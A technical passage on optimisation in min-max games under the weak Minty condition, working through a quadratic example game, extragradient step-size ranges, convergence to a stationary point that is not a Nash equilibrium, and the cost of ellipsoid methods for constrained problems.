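so the distance to z* cannot increase if the step η is longer than ρ. In monotone games shorter steps were always safer, but here a step can be too short.

In the game with f(x, y) = xy − 0.05x² + 0.05y², player 1 chooses x to minimise f and player 2 chooses y to maximise it. The origin satisfies the weak condition with ρ ≈ 0.198. The implicit step converges exactly when η > ρ, and the extragradient method converges for steps between about 0.23 and 0.73. With η = ½, the extragradient method reduces the distance to the origin by 2.7% per round, while with η = 0.1 the distance grows by 0.5%. If ρ is too large compared with 1/L, no step is both long enough for the weak condition and short enough for the extragradient method.

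The method may also converge to a poor point. In this example, if y = 0, player 1's cost is −0.05x², which is highest at x = 0, so the origin is player 1's worst choice. The same is true for player 2, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. Convergence under the weak Minty condition shows only that training settles at a stationary point.

For problems with constraints, Anagnostides and colleagues replace ‖F(z)‖² with the square of the largest violation of the variational inequality at z, and use ρ for the whole constant in front of it. Their ellipsoid method still runs in polynomial time if ρ is at most 1/(72R²L), and Soleymani and colleagues widen this range. Neither method is practical for large networks. With a million parameters, the matrix describing the ellipsoid would have 10¹² entries, and each halving of the error would add about 7 × 10¹² rounds to the bound.
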